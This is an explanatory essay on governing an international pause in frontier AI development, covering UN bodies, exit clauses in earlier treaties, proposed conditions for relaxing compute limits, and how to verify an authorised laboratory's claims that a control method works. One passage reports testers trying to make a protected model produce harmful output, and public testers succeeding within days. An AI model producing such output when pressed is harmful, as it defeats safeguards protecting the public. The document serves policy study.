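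The UN's AI panel assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. In principle, this keeps estimates of danger separate from decisions about how much danger to accept. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel, while richer countries opposed any. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, 2026). Those members have experience that few others have, but they should not assess a decision that could benefit their employers.

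The dialogue has the opposite problem from a council of two great powers: it includes nearly everyone, but its members agree on little. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that finding agreement among 193 countries was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) described American and Chinese reluctance to make collective commitments in Geneva. The next meeting is in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*).

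These bodies could still make an authorised body more accountable. A treaty could require its director to give the panel confidential access to safety results and to answer questions at the dialogue each year. Countries outside the treaty could then challenge the authorised body's reasons in public, and the panel could warn them if the director's account was misleading. Those countries would have no power to stop an experiment unless the treaty gave them votes or keys.

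## Deciding when the pause ends

Someone has to judge when AI development has become safe enough to resume, and the evidence will come from whoever had permission to do research during the pause. If one body had exclusive research rights, it would have run almost every experiment on models beyond the limit. Governments could question its conclusions but would have few results of their own to check them against. If nobody had permission, the evidence would come only from models within the limit, and governments would have to guess how far it applied to stronger ones.

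An authorised body would also have a stake in when the pause ends. If the treaty closed the body at that point, its managers would have a reason to keep asking for another year of research. They would instead have a reason to declare their model safe too early if the treaty let them sell it as soon as the pause ended.

Either stake makes the body's reports less informative. Suppose governments think a new control method has a 20% chance of working. A disinterested laboratory would report success 95% of the time if the method worked and 10% of the time if it did not. A report of success would then raise governments' confidence to 70%. If managers eager to finish reported success for 40% of the methods that did not work, the same report would raise confidence only to 37%.

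### Exit clauses in earlier treaties

Most proposals for a pause say little about how it would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks for guidance in earlier agreements on weapons and the environment.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty** (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, ending the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
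| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** (1968) | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea left in 2003, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty** (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody left, but Russia admitted a violation |
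| **Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol** on ozone (1985, 1987) | Unlimited | One year, after the first four | Nobody left |
| **START** (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Later agreements replaced it |
| **New START** (2010) | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
| **Paris Agreement** (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | The United States left, rejoined and left again |
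| **Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons** (2017) | Unlimited | One year | Nobody left, but no nuclear power had joined |

None of these agreements specifies what its members must achieve before the whole treaty can end. They mainly set out how long the treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied country can leave. Even without an exit clause, general treaty law lets members end a treaty if they all consent, and a fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks the rule on changed circumstances might apply if a country outside an AI agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

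### Four standards for relaxing the limits

A relaxation condition loosens the restrictions once the members have met it. Finke has in mind a cap on training compute that rises in steps. He assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, that some weaker countries stay out, and that no member can switch off another's chips. He judges possible conditions by four standards:

- **Accuracy.** The condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it for profit or somebody tries to keep the restrictions in place.
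- **Verifiability.** Members can tell without dispute whether they have met it.
- **Sovereignty.** A country keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- **Precedent.** Similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His ratings are qualitative judgements.

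| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No relaxation condition** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| **Fixed time limit** | Low | Medium | High | High |
| **Withdrawal after extraordinary events** | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| **A joint global project to develop AI** | Medium | Low | High | Low |
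| **Progress in preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Conditions that members specify later** | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A global project gets only a medium rating for accuracy because it reduces the danger indirectly. It would end the race between companies and leave more room for safety work, but its managers would still have to decide when to build stronger AI. It rates high on verifiability because governments can easily see whether a project exists. It rates low on sovereignty, which fits Finke's concern that the project could become powerful compared with any single member. If the treaty also required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out. The project rates low on precedent because it might need more cooperation than governments have ever managed.

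Finke does not add up his ratings, but a rough score shows how much his ranking of the standards matters. If low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, and the standards get weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, progress in preparedness comes first with 13 points and a global project gets 8. With equal weights, a fixed time limit comes first with 5 points and a global project gets 3. Governments that worried less about AI might therefore accept a fixed time limit.

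Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. Members could ask a council of experts how likely a catastrophe would be if the restrictions ended, but governments might weigh the dangers differently. Members could instead require solutions to particular problems, such as a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce harmful output.

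Practical tests are easier to run but can mislead. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output on ten test cases, and none of them succeeded on all ten. When anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If only an authorised body's staff tested its model, they might stop at a result like the first.

### Five years, with a possible two more

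Finke recommends imposing restrictions first and later working out the conditions for relaxing them. Members would spend the first five years setting up an organisation to propose conditions that dealt with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they could not agree on these conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

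Finke models the delay in choosing conditions on the ozone agreements. The Vienna Convention committed its members to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. AI moves too fast for governments to wait for limits, so Finke would postpone only the conditions for loosening them. By the time members chose those conditions, they would have seen how the restrictions affected safety research.

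A fixed period is simple to verify and gives members time to develop something better. But developers who expect it to expire can prepare for a burst of training, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. Finke does not derive the figures of five and two years. He wants the members rather than the new organisation to have the final say because some governments fear AI more than others, and a joint decision should avoid conditions that are too strict or too lax. If unanimity seemed unlikely, the treaty could require only the agreement of a named group of members.

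The four months' notice for withdrawal is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free from the agreement by then to stay ahead. If no outside country could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because such clauses have caused disputes in other treaties.

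Finke's plan favours whoever wants to resume development, because a government could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and be free to resume after five years. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, favours whoever wants to continue the pause. It has no end date, and either the United States or China can block any permanent loosening. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Under Finke's plan, it would keep them and could start a training run above the limit as soon as its notice expired.

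Members may still have good reasons to stay. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that under certain conditions a moratorium is in a country's own interest. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both hold back. If the first country expects its rival to hold back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. But a government that does not believe these figures could leave anyway.

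### A joint project after the pause

MIRI's researchers oppose an international laboratory that would keep building more powerful AI during the halt, but they include one among the possible conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest that restrictions might end after several developments:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence.
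- Strong controls limit misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored development project exists and proceeds with due caution.

A single project can follow a pause instead of operating during it. During the pause, no laboratory would have a monopoly to protect, and governments could agree on the project's safeguards before there was a powerful new model to fight over. But the evidence governments required before starting the project might have to come from the project's own experiments. Barnett and Scher leave room for an exception by asking what conditions would let a highly secure and monitored project continue during the halt.

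Finke assumes that other developers would remain under the original limits when the project starts, so the pause would not end for everyone. A research monopoly would begin at that point, and its members would need another rule for ending it. They would also have to agree on what "due caution" means, and due caution is much harder to verify than the existence of a project.

### The cost of another year

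The campaign group PauseAI says that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and that if it is, nobody should ever train superintelligence. Even if researchers knew how to control such a system, PauseAI would still require strong democratic control over it.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, objects to demanding near-certainty because waiting has downsides too. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is 0.1%. Safe superintelligence might reduce both. In his simplified model, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations are given.

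Suppose the first year of a pause lowers that risk by 3 points and each later year lowers it by half as much as the year before. If another year must lower the risk by at least 1 point to be justified, the pause should end after two years, but if the threshold is 0.1 points, it should last five. An authorised body would supply most of the data for these estimates, so it could lengthen the pause by exaggerating how much the next year would lower the risk.

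### A disputed report of success

Suppose an authorised body has trained a system beyond the limit, tested it for a year and reported that its control method works. The United States accepts the report and wants to raise the limit tenfold for everyone. China thinks the tests were too easy.

If a single authority decides, its director can raise the limit at once. China has no comparable model on which to repeat the tests, so if it considers the decision dangerous, it must either accept it or leave the treaty. If China is right, every laboratory that uses the new limit may repeat the mistake. The conflict of interest is worst if the same director runs the research and approves the result.

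If China vetoes a change in a council with vetoes, the limit stays where it is. Other members cannot easily tell whether China doubts the method or wants time to catch up. Under MIRI's draft, the United States could negotiate for more tests, raise the matter at a review conference held every three years, or withdraw and lose its large clusters. The authorised body keeps its monopoly while the dispute lasts, so its managers have little reason to help resolve it.

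If a network of laboratories must replicate the result, China can wait for a laboratory it trusts. In the earlier example, confirmation by one independent and disinterested laboratory would raise confidence from 37% to 85%. But each laboratory might first have to train its own model, which could take about two years if they divided the chips. The laboratories would also learn how to build the system before anyone had shown that it was safe.

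Visiting teams could get a quicker answer by testing the authorised body's existing model at its site. They would learn whether the original tests had missed something, but not whether the method would work on a newly trained model. Even a perfect replication might not end the dispute, since China could accept the result and still think the remaining risk too high.

### Separate assessors and expiry dates

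Within one country, a regulator can approve a system without building one itself, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies aircraft. Carlsmith considers this much harder between rival countries. To judge whether an American system was safe, an international assessor might need access to the system's most valuable algorithms, and the US government would fear that Chinese staff would pass them to a secret programme in China. A joint laboratory would reduce this problem if its members already shared the algorithms, but the leading country would have to give up that advantage.

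The assessors could belong to several institutions. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and management. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. One version of *Coordinated Pausing* instead has a single auditor evaluate several developers' models. This would make the results easier to compare but leave nobody to catch the auditor's mistakes.

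A sunset clause ends a permission on a set date unless members renew it. Carlsmith suggests such clauses to prevent international institutions from becoming entrenched. A date alone may achieve little, since governments can keep moving it, as they did with the date for destroying the smallpox stocks. The voting rule matters more, because one friendly government could protect the authorised body's monopoly indefinitely if every major power had to vote to end it. If every major power had to vote to renew it instead, the body would have to convince its critics. The ban on other developers should have a separate expiry date, because otherwise members could end the monopoly only by letting everyone race again.

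### The body's models, staff and lead

The body might have the world's most capable model by the time its monopoly ended. Members could order it to delete the weights but could not confirm that it had. Letting the host country keep the model would give that country a large advantage, and giving every member a copy would make the model easier to steal. Keeping the weights in one place, with the keys split among several parties, would be safer, at least until outside laboratories had similar models.

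Staff who left the body would take much of its knowledge with them. Under the MAGIC proposal, they would have promised not to work on similar projects after leaving. If that promise outlasted the ban, the most experienced people could not help other laboratories work safely, but if it lapsed, the richest company could hire most of them. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Governments could similarly pay some of the body's staff to become independent assessors.

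The lead would take longer to even out. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and a monopoly that shared its findings with both countries could erase it. If only one of them had access, the gap could grow to several years. Members could close the gap gradually by freezing the body's limit at, say, 10²⁷ FLOP and raising everyone else's tenfold each year from 10²⁴. Other developers would have the same limit after three years, and the body could teach them its safety methods in the meantime. The plan would fail if a country outside the treaty was catching up too quickly for the members to wait.
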